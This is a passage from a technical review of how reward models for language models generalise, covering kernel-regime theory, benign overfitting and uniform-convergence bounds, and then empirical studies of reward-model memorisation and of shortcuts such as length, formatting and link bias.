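Freezing the network keeps the kernel fixed, but the eigenvalue conditions fail once there are more comparisons than features. Training every weight avoids this problem by giving the network billions of gradient features, but the kernel may then change during training.

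### How training changes a network's features

Feature learning is the change in a network's internal representation during training. Li and colleagues review an analysis of a very simple case, in which a network has one hidden layer with random initial weights and the label depends on a single direction in the input. The hidden layer takes one gradient step and is then frozen, and the output layer is fit by ridge regression. The gradient step moves the weights of all the hidden neurons along roughly the same line, given by the average of label × input over the training examples.

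Suppose each input has 4,096 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label equals feature 7 when that feature is positive and 0 otherwise. If we multiply each input by its label and average the results, the average is about 0.5 for feature 7 and close to 0 for the rest. With 100,000 examples, the chance errors in the other 4,095 features form a vector of length 0.14, so the average points within about 16 degrees of feature 7's direction. With 4,096 examples it is about 55 degrees off, compared with nearly 90 for a random direction.

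After the step, the neurons respond more strongly to feature 7, so two inputs now count as similar mainly when they agree on that feature. A kernel that treats all 4,096 features alike at the start will still do so after training on any number of labels. If the step is large enough, the new features do better on some targets than any such kernel can.

Li and colleagues also measured the change over a whole training run, using a small network trained on handwritten digits and a convolutional network trained on photographs. As training went on, a growing share of the variation in the labels lay along the strongest directions of the network's 500 features, which means the network's own kernel was becoming better suited to the task.

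Even an infinitely wide network can learn features if its starting weights and learning rate scale with width differently than the kernel theory assumes. The theory also usually assumes the network's output starts at exactly zero. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, with ordinary random starting weights, the error of a very wide network in the kernel regime shrinks only as n^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the target is. Here n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the error would take about 20 times as many examples. They take this as a sign that the theory doesn't match how real networks behave.

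### The degree limit

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved a limit on what a fixed kernel can learn. They assumed that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and that the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network has this property at any depth if the starting weights are random and normally distributed. When the number of training examples, n, lies between d^k and d^(k+1), and not too close to either end, kernel methods learn at most the best degree-k polynomial approximation to the target. This approximation is linear for k = 1 and also includes squares and products of two features for k = 2.

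The number of possible terms explains the limit. With d features there are about d²/2 squares and pairwise products, and a kernel that treats all directions alike has to estimate all of them together because it can't single out the one that matters.

For d = 4,096, learning the quadratic part takes on the order of 4,096², or 16.8 million, examples. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons is far smaller, so only the linear part is learnable.

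This could matter for preferences that depend on the prompt. Suppose raters like long answers to complicated questions and short answers to simple ones. The reward then contains the product complexity × length, with both measured from their averages. A reward linear in complexity and length can't represent this, because both responses answer the same prompt. A term for complexity alone cancels out of the reward margin, and a term for length alone has the same effect whatever the question. But if the product is already a feature of the pretrained network's hidden state, the preference is linear in the network's features and the limit does no harm.

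How far a kernel falls short depends on the target. When the target is a single ReLU neuron and the inputs are normally distributed, the target's linear part accounts for 73% of its variance, and the linear and quadratic parts together account for 97%. The kernel can therefore do quite well with 100,000 examples, but some error remains for any number of examples that grows only as a power of d. A network with one hidden neuron learns the same target from roughly d log d examples, which is about 34,000 for d = 4,096, up to a constant.

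The gap is far wider for the target x³ − 3x, where x is one of the features. This target has no linear or quadratic component. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the kernel does no better than a constant prediction until n approaches d³, which is 69 billion examples here.

Networks don't learn every such target easily either. Gradient descent works well on the single neuron because the neuron's linear part makes the average of label × input point in the right direction. That average is zero for x³ − 3x, and also for complexity × length if the two are independent, so the first step makes no progress. Li and colleagues note that the information exponent, essentially the lowest degree present in the target, governs how many examples stochastic gradient descent needs before it starts to learn. The single-neuron result therefore doesn't prove that a deep reward model will learn preferences that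 depend on the prompt.

A simulation by Ghorbani and colleagues has the same gap. Linearised networks with 30 or 50 inputs failed to beat a constant prediction on a cubic target. An ordinary network could fit the target well, but only after the researchers had set its first layer using their knowledge of the answer. This shows that an ordinary network can represent a good fit, but not whether training would find it.

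### When the data vary in only a few directions

Real inputs are not spread evenly over all their dimensions. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, extended the result to data with d₀ prominent directions on which the target depends, each with r² times the variance of the others. The limit then depends on the effective dimension,

d_eff = max(d₀, d / r²).

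With d = 4,096 and 50 prominent directions, the effective dimension is 50 if each prominent direction has at least 82 times the variance of each remaining direction. The quadratic part then needs about 50², or 2,500, examples, so 100,000 comparisons are plenty. That number is also close to the cubic part's threshold of 50³, or 125,000. Fifty variables have only 22,100 distinct cubic terms, so the kernel might learn much of the cubic part too. The theorem describes very large dimensions and doesn't determine what happens this close to a threshold.

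Kernels can rival networks when the data vary most along the directions that determine the target. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 60,000 small pictures of clothing. Networks and their kernel counterparts were about equally accurate on the original pictures, where broad shapes account for most of the variation and largely determine the labels. As the researchers added fine-grained noise, which made the variation more even, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the networks'. It also fell much faster when they replaced the broad shapes with noise, leaving only fine detail to identify the object. They found the same result when they repeated this second experiment on photographs with convolutional networks and their kernel counterparts.

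In their synthetic tests with 1,024 dimensions, 16 of them relevant, trained networks again had much lower error than kernels. But the networks also got worse as the relevant directions became less prominent, which the theory didn't predict.

These experiments suggest that the nominal size of a reward model's hidden states matters less than whether the directions in which two responses differ most also determine which one people prefer. If they do, a fixed kernel may lose little. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues point out that architectures with locality and weight sharing also let a method escape the degree limit, and language models share weights across positions in a text.

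### The same eigenvalues decide whether noise does harm

A low effective dimension makes the target easier to learn, but it also leaves fewer weak directions in which to hide noise. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Li and colleagues give the order of the error that noise adds when a kernel interpolates. With n between d^k and d^(k+1), it is

d^k / n + n / d^(k+1).

As in linear regression, the first term comes from the strong directions and the second from having too few weak ones. Here the strong directions are the roughly d^k that the kernel has learned.

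| Dimensions | Comparisons | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.0006 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The figures omit constants, so only their rough size is meaningful. Interpolating noisy labels on 100,000 comparisons does little harm in 4,096 dimensions but a lot in 50. More data can also make things worse for a while. In 4,096 dimensions, the sum of the two terms rises from 0.05 to 0.06 as the number of comparisons grows from 100,000 to a million.

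In the first of those cases, a kernel could overfit benignly and still be a poor reward model, because it would learn only the linear part of the preference. Ghorbani and colleagues found in 2019 that, for such n, a ridge penalty near zero already gives the lowest error that any kernel method of this kind can reach, but that error still includes everything in the target above degree k.

### What the logistic loss changes

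Replacing squared error with the logistic loss doesn't remove the degree limit for a fixed kernel. Whatever the loss, a kernel method with the usual penalty produces a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and the lower bound of Ghorbani and colleagues applies to every such sum.

The formulas for benign overfitting depend on the loss. Squared error pushes every margin towards a target, whereas the logistic loss has a gradient of size σ(−m) with respect to the margin m. That is 0.95 for a pair that the model orders wrongly, with a margin of −3, and 0.00005 for one that it orders correctly, with a margin of 10. Late in training, the few pairs that the model still gets wrong therefore dominate the updates, and in noisy data many of those pairs are mislabelled.

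Once the model orders every training pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so no finite solution minimizes it. For a linear model, gradient descent converges to the weight direction that makes the smallest training margin as large as possible. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) restates this result alongside its counterpart for squared error, where training reaches the interpolating solution with the smallest weights. The two solutions can rank new responses differently.

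The growing margins also worsen the held-out loss, much as extra epochs can. So overfitting in a reward model trained to interpolation can be benign for accuracy but not for the loss, unless someone rescales the scores afterwards.

### Is fine-tuning close to kernel regression?

A defender of the kernel account can reply that reward models start from pretrained weights, which already produce useful features, rather than from random ones. Training on comparisons would then need to change each weight only slightly, and the gradients at the starting weights would still describe the network well throughout training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) applies the kernel approach to pretrained models.

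If that is right, the degree limit is a much weaker constraint. It assumes a kernel that treats all directions alike, but a pretrained network's kernel reflects what the network has learned about text. Such a kernel could assign high similarity to two comparisons in which the better response corrects an arithmetic error, even if the responses share few words. The kernel would stay fixed while the reward model trains, but feature learning during pretraining would already have shaped it.

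The new linear head complicates the kernel account. If v is the head's list of weights and φ(x) the hidden state, the gradient of the score with respect to a weight θ inside the network is v · ∂φ(x)/∂θ, which depends on v. The head's weights start out random, and as training changes them, the part of the kernel that comes from the rest of the network changes too, even if the hidden states barely move. Doubling the head's weights quadruples that part. Fitting the head first, with the rest of the network frozen, would reduce the problem.

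To check how well the approximation holds, a developer can compute the kernel on a few hundred comparisons before and after training. The size of the change divided by the size of the original kernel should stay close to zero if the kernel account applies. In an experiment in Litman and Guo (2026), *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, this ratio peaked at 4.8 and settled at 2.4, so the kernel had changed greatly. The experiment covered one network on one task, and a fine-tuned reward model could behave quite differently. A more direct test is to train both the real network and its linear approximation on the same comparisons and see whether they rank new pairs the same way.

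### Kernels from the trained network

Even if the kernel changes during training, one can analyse the final kernel, which is defined by the trained network's features just as a frozen network's kernel is defined by its features. Li and colleagues describe work that trains a network's first layer and then derives error bounds for kernel ridge regression on the resulting features, with a single neuron as one example.

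Using the same comparisons to train the features and to analyse the kernel is risky. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 coin-flip labels by building a feature that is larger for whichever response won. On those 1,000 pairs, the kernel has one very strong direction that matches the labels perfectly. The kernel looks ideal by the usual measures, but it predicts new coin flips no better than chance.

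Splitting the data avoids this. If a developer trains the whole network on half the comparisons and then fits a new head on the other half, the kernel is fixed with respect to the second half. The formulas for kernel regression then apply, and the only remaining approximation is in the loss. However, they describe the refitted head, not the one the network learned along with its features.

### Noise that only some inputs reveal

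Benign overfitting is especially sensitive to a change in the data because it depends on the interpolating model's errors lying in weak directions, where ordinary inputs hardly vary. In the earlier case of 10,000 examples, with 10 strong directions and a million weak ones with variance 0.0001, the weak directions added error equal to about 1% of the noise variance. That error is proportional to the variance of new inputs along those directions, so if the variance were 100 times larger, the added error would be about equal to the noise variance, even with the same weights. A policy optimized for high scores could produce such inputs.

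### Bounds that don't rely on a kernel

Classical statistical theory explains overfitting through uniform convergence, which needs no kernel. A class of models has this property if, with high probability, training error on a large enough sample is close to true error for every model in the class at once. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, this is useful because the training error of whichever model training picks is then a reliable guide to its performance on new data. The guarantee holds only if the class has limited capacity, meaning a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels.

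A large network can fit arbitrary labels. If it is trained on comparisons labeled by coin flips, it can reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs but only 50% on new ones. A bound that covers every setting of the weights and every source of data must therefore allow for a gap of 50 points. Such a bound is useless because, even with perfect training accuracy, it guarantees only chance accuracy on new pairs.

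Litman and Guo cite a 2019 argument by Nagarajan and Kolter that uniform convergence is insufficient for deep learning, even if one tries to fix it by counting only the networks that training would produce from ordinary data. A linear reward is enough to show how this fix can fail.

Suppose the chosen response always exceeds the rejected one by 1 on a quality feature, and the two also differ on 200,000 irrelevant features, with each difference normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.01. One gradient step from zero on 1,000 comparisons gives each feature a weight proportional to the sum of its differences. Up to a common factor, the margin on a new pair is 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 141, so the model almost never gets a new pair wrong. The margins on the training pairs are about 3,000, because each pair's irrelevant differences contributed to the weights and so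 increase its own margin.

Reversing the sign of every irrelevant difference in the training set produces a mirrored dataset that is exactly as likely as the original, but the model has a margin of about −1,000 on every pair in it. Its error on this sample is therefore 100%, although its true error is practically zero. A uniform bound has to cover a model trained on any ordinary dataset and tested on any other, including the mirror image, so it must allow for a gap of 100 points. The bound therefore fails to show that this model predicts new pairs almost perfectly.

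None of this contradicts the classical theorems, which guarantee a small gap when the class is simple but don't predict a large one when it is complex. A network that interpolates and still predicts well falls outside that guarantee. When Sterkenburg and colleagues hold that the classical theory can't account for benign interpolation, they mean that it doesn't explain why such a network should succeed.

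Uniform convergence still works well for short lists of models. If a developer tests 100 checkpoints on the same 10,000 independent held-out pairs, a standard bound puts all 100 measured accuracies within 2.1 percentage points of their true values with 95% probability. The number of weights in the network doesn't affect this bound. Developers can use it to check whether a reward model overfits, but not to find out why.

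A predictor can also have high training error and still do well on new examples. Ranade and Sahai study a linear model in which every example contains the same weak signal along with a large amount of irrelevant variation. Fitting the labels exactly gives the signal too little weight. A predictor that gives it enough weight overshoots the labels on the training examples, because it also picks up the irrelevant variation in them. With 50,000 irrelevant dimensions and a signal that has 100 times the variance of each, exact fitting needs 500 examples to reduce test error to a quarter of its starting value, while the best predictor of the same form needs about 15. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent at a high learning rate comes close to that best predictor, even though its training error grows large.

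This offers a possible reason, unrelated to label noise, for training on each example only once, since the model has no label noise. It applies only loosely to reward models, because the logistic loss doesn't penalise a margin for being too wide in the right direction, so overshooting wouldn't produce a high training loss.

### Rates for deep preference models

Other theoretical work bounds how fast error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Li and colleagues describe such bounds for the deep network that best fits the training data, given an architecture chosen to suit the problem. For a target with r derivatives in d dimensions, the best guaranteed squared error shrinks as n^(−2r/(2r+d)), where n is the number of training examples. With r = 2, halving the error takes about 5 times as many examples in 5 dimensions but about 12,000 times as many in 50. A useful rate for text therefore has to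 assume that the score depends on only a few directions in the input or has some other simple structure.

A deep Bradley-Terry model needs further assumptions. A single score has to explain everyone's choices, and the raters' comparisons have to connect the responses well enough to determine that score. The true margins also have to be bounded, because a choice reveals little about a wide margin. The information one comparison gives about its margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more likely choice. This is 0.197 at a margin of 1 and 0.0066 at a margin of 5, so the wider margin takes about 30 times as many comparisons to estimate with the same precision.

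The theory also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network. Li and colleagues point out that the training loss isn't convex, so gradient descent may not find it. For reward models the assumption is false, since developers start from pretrained weights and often stop after one epoch to avoid the best fit to the training data. A rate for the best-fitting network can show that the comparisons contain enough information to learn the score, but not that the usual training method learns it without overfitting.

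### Attempts to cover both regimes

To describe networks whose kernels change, Li and colleagues recently proposed treating a network as linear regression on features that change during training. Because the full equations are hard to solve, they propose a simplified version in which training can only rotate and rescale a fixed set of features. They offer it as a prototype for studying feature learning and don't claim a guarantee for real networks.

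Litman and Guo claim a theory that holds for any amount of feature learning. They treat the errors on all the training examples as one vector and add up how much loss training removes in each direction over the whole run. They call the directions in which training removes some loss the signal channel, and the rest the reservoir. Errors in the reservoir can't affect any prediction on new data, because training never acted on them. For squared error, they also prove that a linear formula gives the exact changes in a network's predictions on new inputs from the changes on its training examples. In the experiment where the kernel changed so much, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual changes and a relative error of 0.17.

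The proofs cover interpolation less fully than the theory's scope suggests. A network that has fitted all its labels has no errors left in the reservoir, so the exact result gives no guarantee for it, leaving only weaker bounds for directions in which training removed little loss. The linear formula also depends on the path that training took, so developers can use it to describe a finished run but not to predict whether a reward model will overfit. The exact link between training and test predictions holds for squared error but not for the logistic loss.

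Litman and Guo also derive a practical rule. In each batch of b examples, a weight should change only if

(mean gradient)² > (variance of the gradient across examples) / (b − 1).

Suppose a weight's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1. With 33 examples the threshold is 0.031, so the squared mean of 0.01 is too small and the weight does not change. With 129 examples the threshold falls to 0.008 and the weight changes. A pattern shared by many comparisons will pass this test more easily than one found only in a single mislabelled pair.

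They report that the rule improves direct preference optimisation when the preferences are noisy, and that it keeps the policy three times closer to its starting model. This is their closest result to reward modelling, though it involves no separate reward model. The evidence on the degree limit comes from synthetic data and small image datasets, and the evidence on changing features comes from image classifiers. Neither Zhu and colleagues, in their experiments with noisy labels, nor Pukdee and colleagues, in theirs with frozen features, measured whether a reward model's kernel stays fixed when all its weights are trained.

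## What reward models memorise and which shortcuts they learn

Researchers can find out which comparisons a deep reward model has memorised by retraining it without them. In July 2026 Verhoeven and colleagues did this for two large sets of human preferences. They found more memorisation on pairs with a clear winner than on close calls. They also found that the models applied simple rules, such as favouring the longer response, to new pairs and memorised the training pairs that broke those rules.

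### Measuring memorisation pair by pair

A pair's counterfactual memorisation is its seen accuracy minus its unseen accuracy. Seen accuracy is the average probability that reward models trained on the pair give to the right answer, and unseen accuracy is the same average for reward models trained without it.

The first dataset, PRISM, comes from about 1,400 people in 38 countries who talked with language models and rated each response from 1 to 100. In the first turn of a conversation, they saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 models. The model with the highest-rated response then wrote all the later responses. This gives 57,900 pairs of responses. The second dataset, Community, comes from about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses by a single model. Each choice gives three pairs, matching the chosen response with each of the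 others, for a total of 137,000.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3.2-1B. To save compute, they used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a correction of rank 32 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 4.2 million. They trained 22.5 million numbers per model, or 2% of the model. Most of the studies they cite find that low-rank fine-tuning leads to less memorisation than training every weight, so an ordinary reward model might memorise more than theirs did.

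All of a person's pairs were left out together, and each person was left out of 5 of the 25 runs. The measure therefore reflects more than memorisation of a single pair, because when a pair is in the training set, so are the same person's other choices, including other comparisons of the same responses. Verhoeven and colleagues think this matters little, because memorisation varies much more among one person's pairs than between people.

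The models ranked most pairs accurately whether or not they had trained on them, and few pairs showed high memorisation. After the first epoch, accuracy on new people fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community, so stopping there would have recovered only two or three points. The models would still have misranked 35% and 28% of new pairs, partly because people disagree and partly for reasons unrelated to the number of epochs.

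### Which features go with memorisation

To see which kinds of pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues used software and language models to label each response with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' information about the raters and the models. They then trained small networks to predict a pair's seen accuracy, unseen accuracy and memorisation from the differences between its chosen and rejected responses.

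Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide credit for each prediction among the features. A feature's credit is the average change in the prediction from adding it to the others. The table gives the average size of this credit for several groups of features. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter, and they are not probabilities.

| Group of features | PRISM: seen | PRISM: unseen | PRISM: memorisation | Community: seen | Community: unseen | Community: memorisation |
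|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Human margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Facts about the rater | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

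Together, the features explain 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and about a third on Community. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each unseen accuracy is an average over only five runs. If a pair's predicted probability typically varies by 0.15 from run to run, the five-run average is off by about 0.07. These errors mostly cancel when averaged over tens of thousands of pairs, so they lower the share of variation explained more than they distort the averages in the table.

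### Why pairs with a clear winner stand out

The human margin is how much better the rater says the chosen response is. On PRISM, seen accuracy rose steadily with the human margin, while unseen accuracy hardly changed except at the extremes. Memorisation was therefore highest where people's preferences were strongest. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, because they think a good reward model would use general rules for obvious cases and memorise only subtle or controversial ones.

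The result is surprising if reward models mainly memorise noise. When a rater scores two responses 51 and 50, the choice is close to a coin flip, so a model that memorises noise should have its largest gap between seen and unseen accuracy on such pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues point to the Bradley-Terry loss, which rewards growing confidence about pairs the model already ranks correctly. But unseen accuracy barely depends on the human margin, which suggests the model can't tell strong preferences from weak ones by reading the responses, so something in training must distinguish them.

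On PRISM, the training objective may do so. Verhoeven and colleagues sorted the human margins into four equal groups and assigned them bonuses of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, following the method Meta used for Llama 2. In that method the loss is

loss = −log σ(reward margin − bonus),

so a pair with a bonus of 1 needs a reward margin of 2 to reach the loss that a pair without a bonus reaches at 1. Those two margins correspond to predicted probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. The objective alone could therefore raise seen accuracy on pairs with strong preferences. (The formula in their appendix adds the bonus, which would do the opposite. But it also subtracts the chosen response's score from itself, so it is probably misprinted.)

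Pairs that share responses could produce the same pattern. As with the rankings of Ouyang and colleagues, training mostly changes the scores of the top and bottom responses. If a rater ranks four responses and all scores start equal, the first update moves the scores by +3, +1, −1 and −3 units. The reward margin between the top and bottom responses grows by 6 units, and the margin between neighbours by only 2. The top and bottom responses also have the largest human margin, so a network that only memorised a score for each response would seem to favour easy pairs.

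Verhoeven and colleagues also found the pattern on Community, where the objective could not include a bonus because raters gave no scores. They estimated the human margin from prompts that several people had answered, by comparing how often people chose each response. But when people disagree about a pair, the training data contain it with both labels, and no reward model can fit both. If 60% prefer A, the best prediction gives A a probability of 0.6, and the average probability it gives to the recorded labels is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If 90% prefer A, the average is 0.82. Seen accuracy would therefore rise with agreement even if the model never favoured easy pairs.

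Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Training on PRISM without the bonus, and with only one pair per prompt, would show how much of the effect remains. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, including each pair in eight runs and leaving it out of two. Memorisation was slightly higher, the scores correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same groups of features mattered most. The finding therefore holds for the larger model too, but a rerun on the same kind of data can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the dataset.

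### Recognising the writer and the rater

On PRISM, the model that wrote a response mattered more for memorisation than any other group of features. The reward models were never given the names of the 21 models, so they must have picked up differences in how those models write. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 models in nearly the same order as the users' ratings did, agreeing on more than nine in ten pairs. When a usually weaker model won a comparison, accuracy fell somewhat on seen comparisons and much further on unseen ones, because the reward models had learned which styles tend to win and had to memorise the exceptions.

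Some of the credit that the reward model seems to give for a response model's identity is probably credit for quality, since better models write better answers on average and 84 features can't capture everything that makes an answer good. But if the reward model relies on the house style of a strong model, it will misjudge other writers, undervaluing good answers in an unfamiliar style and overvaluing bad ones that copy the familiar style. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest leaving all the answers from some response models out of the training data and testing the reward model on them.

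On Community, a single model wrote every response, and facts about the raters mattered more. Most of this effect came from raters with no more than a secondary education. The reward models predicted these raters' choices much less well when they had not trained on them. Their English and topics were similar to other raters', but about nine in ten had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised an artefact of how the dataset was collected.

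The evidence for this is thin. If people in the second wave answered less consistently, accuracy on unseen data would also be low, and the model could raise accuracy on seen data only by overfitting to their noise. If they instead had different tastes, the cause would be too little data from people like them. Giving both waves the same prompts twice would show whether the second wave answers less consistently.

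### Length, compliance and the exceptions

On both datasets, length and complexity mattered about twice as much for accuracy on unseen examples as for accuracy on seen ones. The following invented numbers show how this can happen.

| | Unseen accuracy | Seen accuracy | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer response won | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| The shorter response won | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

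The model favours longer responses more strongly on new pairs than on training pairs, where it has memorised many of the exceptions to the rule that longer is better. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation.

The same happened with compliance. The reward models did best on pairs in which only the chosen response did what the user asked, and did worse when the rater had preferred a refusal. On PRISM, they had to memorise many of the pairs in which raters preferred a response with a disclaimer. On Community, the responses rarely differed in whether they complied, so that dataset provides little evidence about refusals.

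Of the feature groups in the table, sycophancy mattered least. One sycophancy feature, accepting the user's framing without question, was associated with high memorisation on both datasets, because the models had not learned a general preference for it and did worse on new pairs in which only the chosen response had it.

Verhoeven and colleagues also looked for features they had not chosen in advance. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a long vector of numbers as a short list of active features, to the difference between the two responses' hidden states. They allowed 32 features, with about four active at a time, and had a language model describe each one. On PRISM, the pairs that the reward models ranked correctly whether or not they had trained on them tended to have long, neutral and compliant preferred responses. The most heavily memorised pairs had brief preferred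 responses, sometimes a single word. On Community, the features separated the groups of pairs much less clearly.

This agrees with the earlier analysis but doesn't confirm it independently. Without extra guidance, the autoencoder produced many near-duplicate features, so the researchers also trained it to distinguish pairs by their seen and unseen accuracy. Both analyses find only associations. For instance, longer responses may contain more information, and the reward model may be responding to that rather than to length.

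### How a wrong rule passes the held-out test

Unlike fitting noise, learning a shortcut doesn't lower a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, as with the narrow model described earlier, which favoured length.

Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that always choosing the longer response picked the response labelled better on 56% to 63% of pairs in three datasets: WebGPT (answers to general questions, judged by people), Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues in which a language model was instructed to write better and worse responses). This rule involves no memorisation, so it would do equally well on training and held-out pairs.

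The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained did better than this, but their scores still followed length closely. The researchers tried several remedies, two of which appear below. The correlations are between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer response | Accuracy | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
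| Ordinary training | Accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| | Correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length-balanced data | Accuracy | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| | Correlation with length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Added random pairs | Accuracy | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| | Correlation with length | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The data was balanced by removing pairs until the longer response won no more often than the shorter one. This broke the link between reward and length on two datasets, but accuracy fell on all three. Balancing leaves less data to train on, which may explain part of the fall. A reward model that ignores length also makes fewer correct guesses if the held-out pairs still favour longer responses. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data can therefore fall when a reward model stops using a shortcut.

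The random pairs worked better. Each pair labels a response that lost on its own prompt as better than a response that won on a different prompt, so relevance to the prompt predicts the label and length doesn't. The correlation between reward and length fell on every dataset, and accuracy didn't drop.

Reward still correlated strongly with length on RLCD after balancing, which shows that a model can learn a length preference even from data where length no longer predicts the winner. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy pairs dominate training. Their models' few confident predictions closely followed length, and when a model was confidently wrong, it had usually chosen the longer response. Kernel regression also predicts that a model learns features that vary widely, such as length, sooner than subtle ones.

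In their best-known experiment, they trained a policy on a formula that rewarded responses for being close to a target length, instead of on the learned reward. On WebGPT, a panel of language models preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. The panel may have favoured longer answers, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reward model had learned nothing else of value. But when the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the panel preferred the result only 48% of the time.

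Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one won would expose a reward model's bias toward length. Suppose the longer response wins 63% of the time. A reward model that is right on 90% of those pairs and 45% of the others has an overall accuracy of 73%. A model that is right on 73% of both has the same overall accuracy, but only the first will wrongly reward a policy for writing longer answers.

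According to Verhoeven and colleagues' review, later studies found that reward models also depend too much on formatting (*From Lists to Emojis*, 2025), style (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025), and which model wrote the response (*CHARM*, 2026).

Causal confusion occurs when a learner credits an outcome to something that merely accompanies its cause. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, where the learned rewards had very low test error but failed in situations unlike the training data. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information about the situation could each make the confusion worse. Label noise can therefore give a network something false to memorise and also make it harder to tell a cause from a feature that accompanies it.

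### Finding out which features a reward model uses

One way to recover these features is to regress a reward model's scores on traits of the responses. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset for 19 traits. They then fitted

score = constant for the prompt + sum of β over the traits the response has.

A β of 2 for a trait means that a response with it scores 2 points higher than one without it, if their other labelled traits are the same. They compared two versions of an open reward model with 435 million parameters, one trained with the Anthropic data and one without. The β for harmlessness was −0.85 without the data and 2.09 with it. The β for eloquence, which they counted as an unintended influence, fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so preference data can weaken a style bias as well as create one.

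Even the version trained on this dataset misranked 26% of its pairs, so it was far from fitting them perfectly. Both versions disagreed with the human label on 18% of all pairs, and only the newly trained one disagreed on another 8%. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs both versions ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those both got wrong. Many of the labels the reward model failed to fit may therefore have been mistakes or close calls. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may also share a bias.

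Showing that a trait causes a higher score requires changing something inside the model, which a regression doesn't do. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an attempt with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same Anthropic data. The project trained sparse autoencoders on six layers, found the features with the largest estimated effect on the score, and removed them one at a time. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

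Some of the rules this uncovered were crude. The reward model gave lower scores to responses containing web addresses. It gave a correct answer a higher score if the response then told the user "You're right, I'm wrong", or if the exchange included an added thank-you and a "No problem!" Removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the difference in score, so other features must have contributed. The project examined only the 2,000 pairs with the widest reward margins, out of about 155,000, and its test prompts were short and artificial.

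A commenter on the post traced the dislike of web addresses to the training data. The string "https://" appeared only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected one in 940. Always choosing the response without the link would be right on 83% of those pairs, and should be about as accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. Raters may have disliked the links because the language models had made them up. If so, the reward model learned to penalise links in general instead of only invented ones, and a policy trained on it would avoid useful links too.

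### Do preferences survive a paraphrase?

If reward models relied mainly on surface style, rewording responses should change the models' accuracy. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized RewardBench*, using 2,830 pairs of responses. For each question, a language model had written one response that met a particular user's stated needs and one that deliberately avoided them. A second language model then reworded every response, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 percentage points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models were responding to meaning.

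This is good evidence that they didn't depend on particular phrases. It is much weaker evidence about the shortcuts that Verhoeven and colleagues found, because a paraphrase that keeps the content will usually be about as long as the original and will comply with the request, or refuse it, as the original did. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual preferences change, if about as many pairs go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

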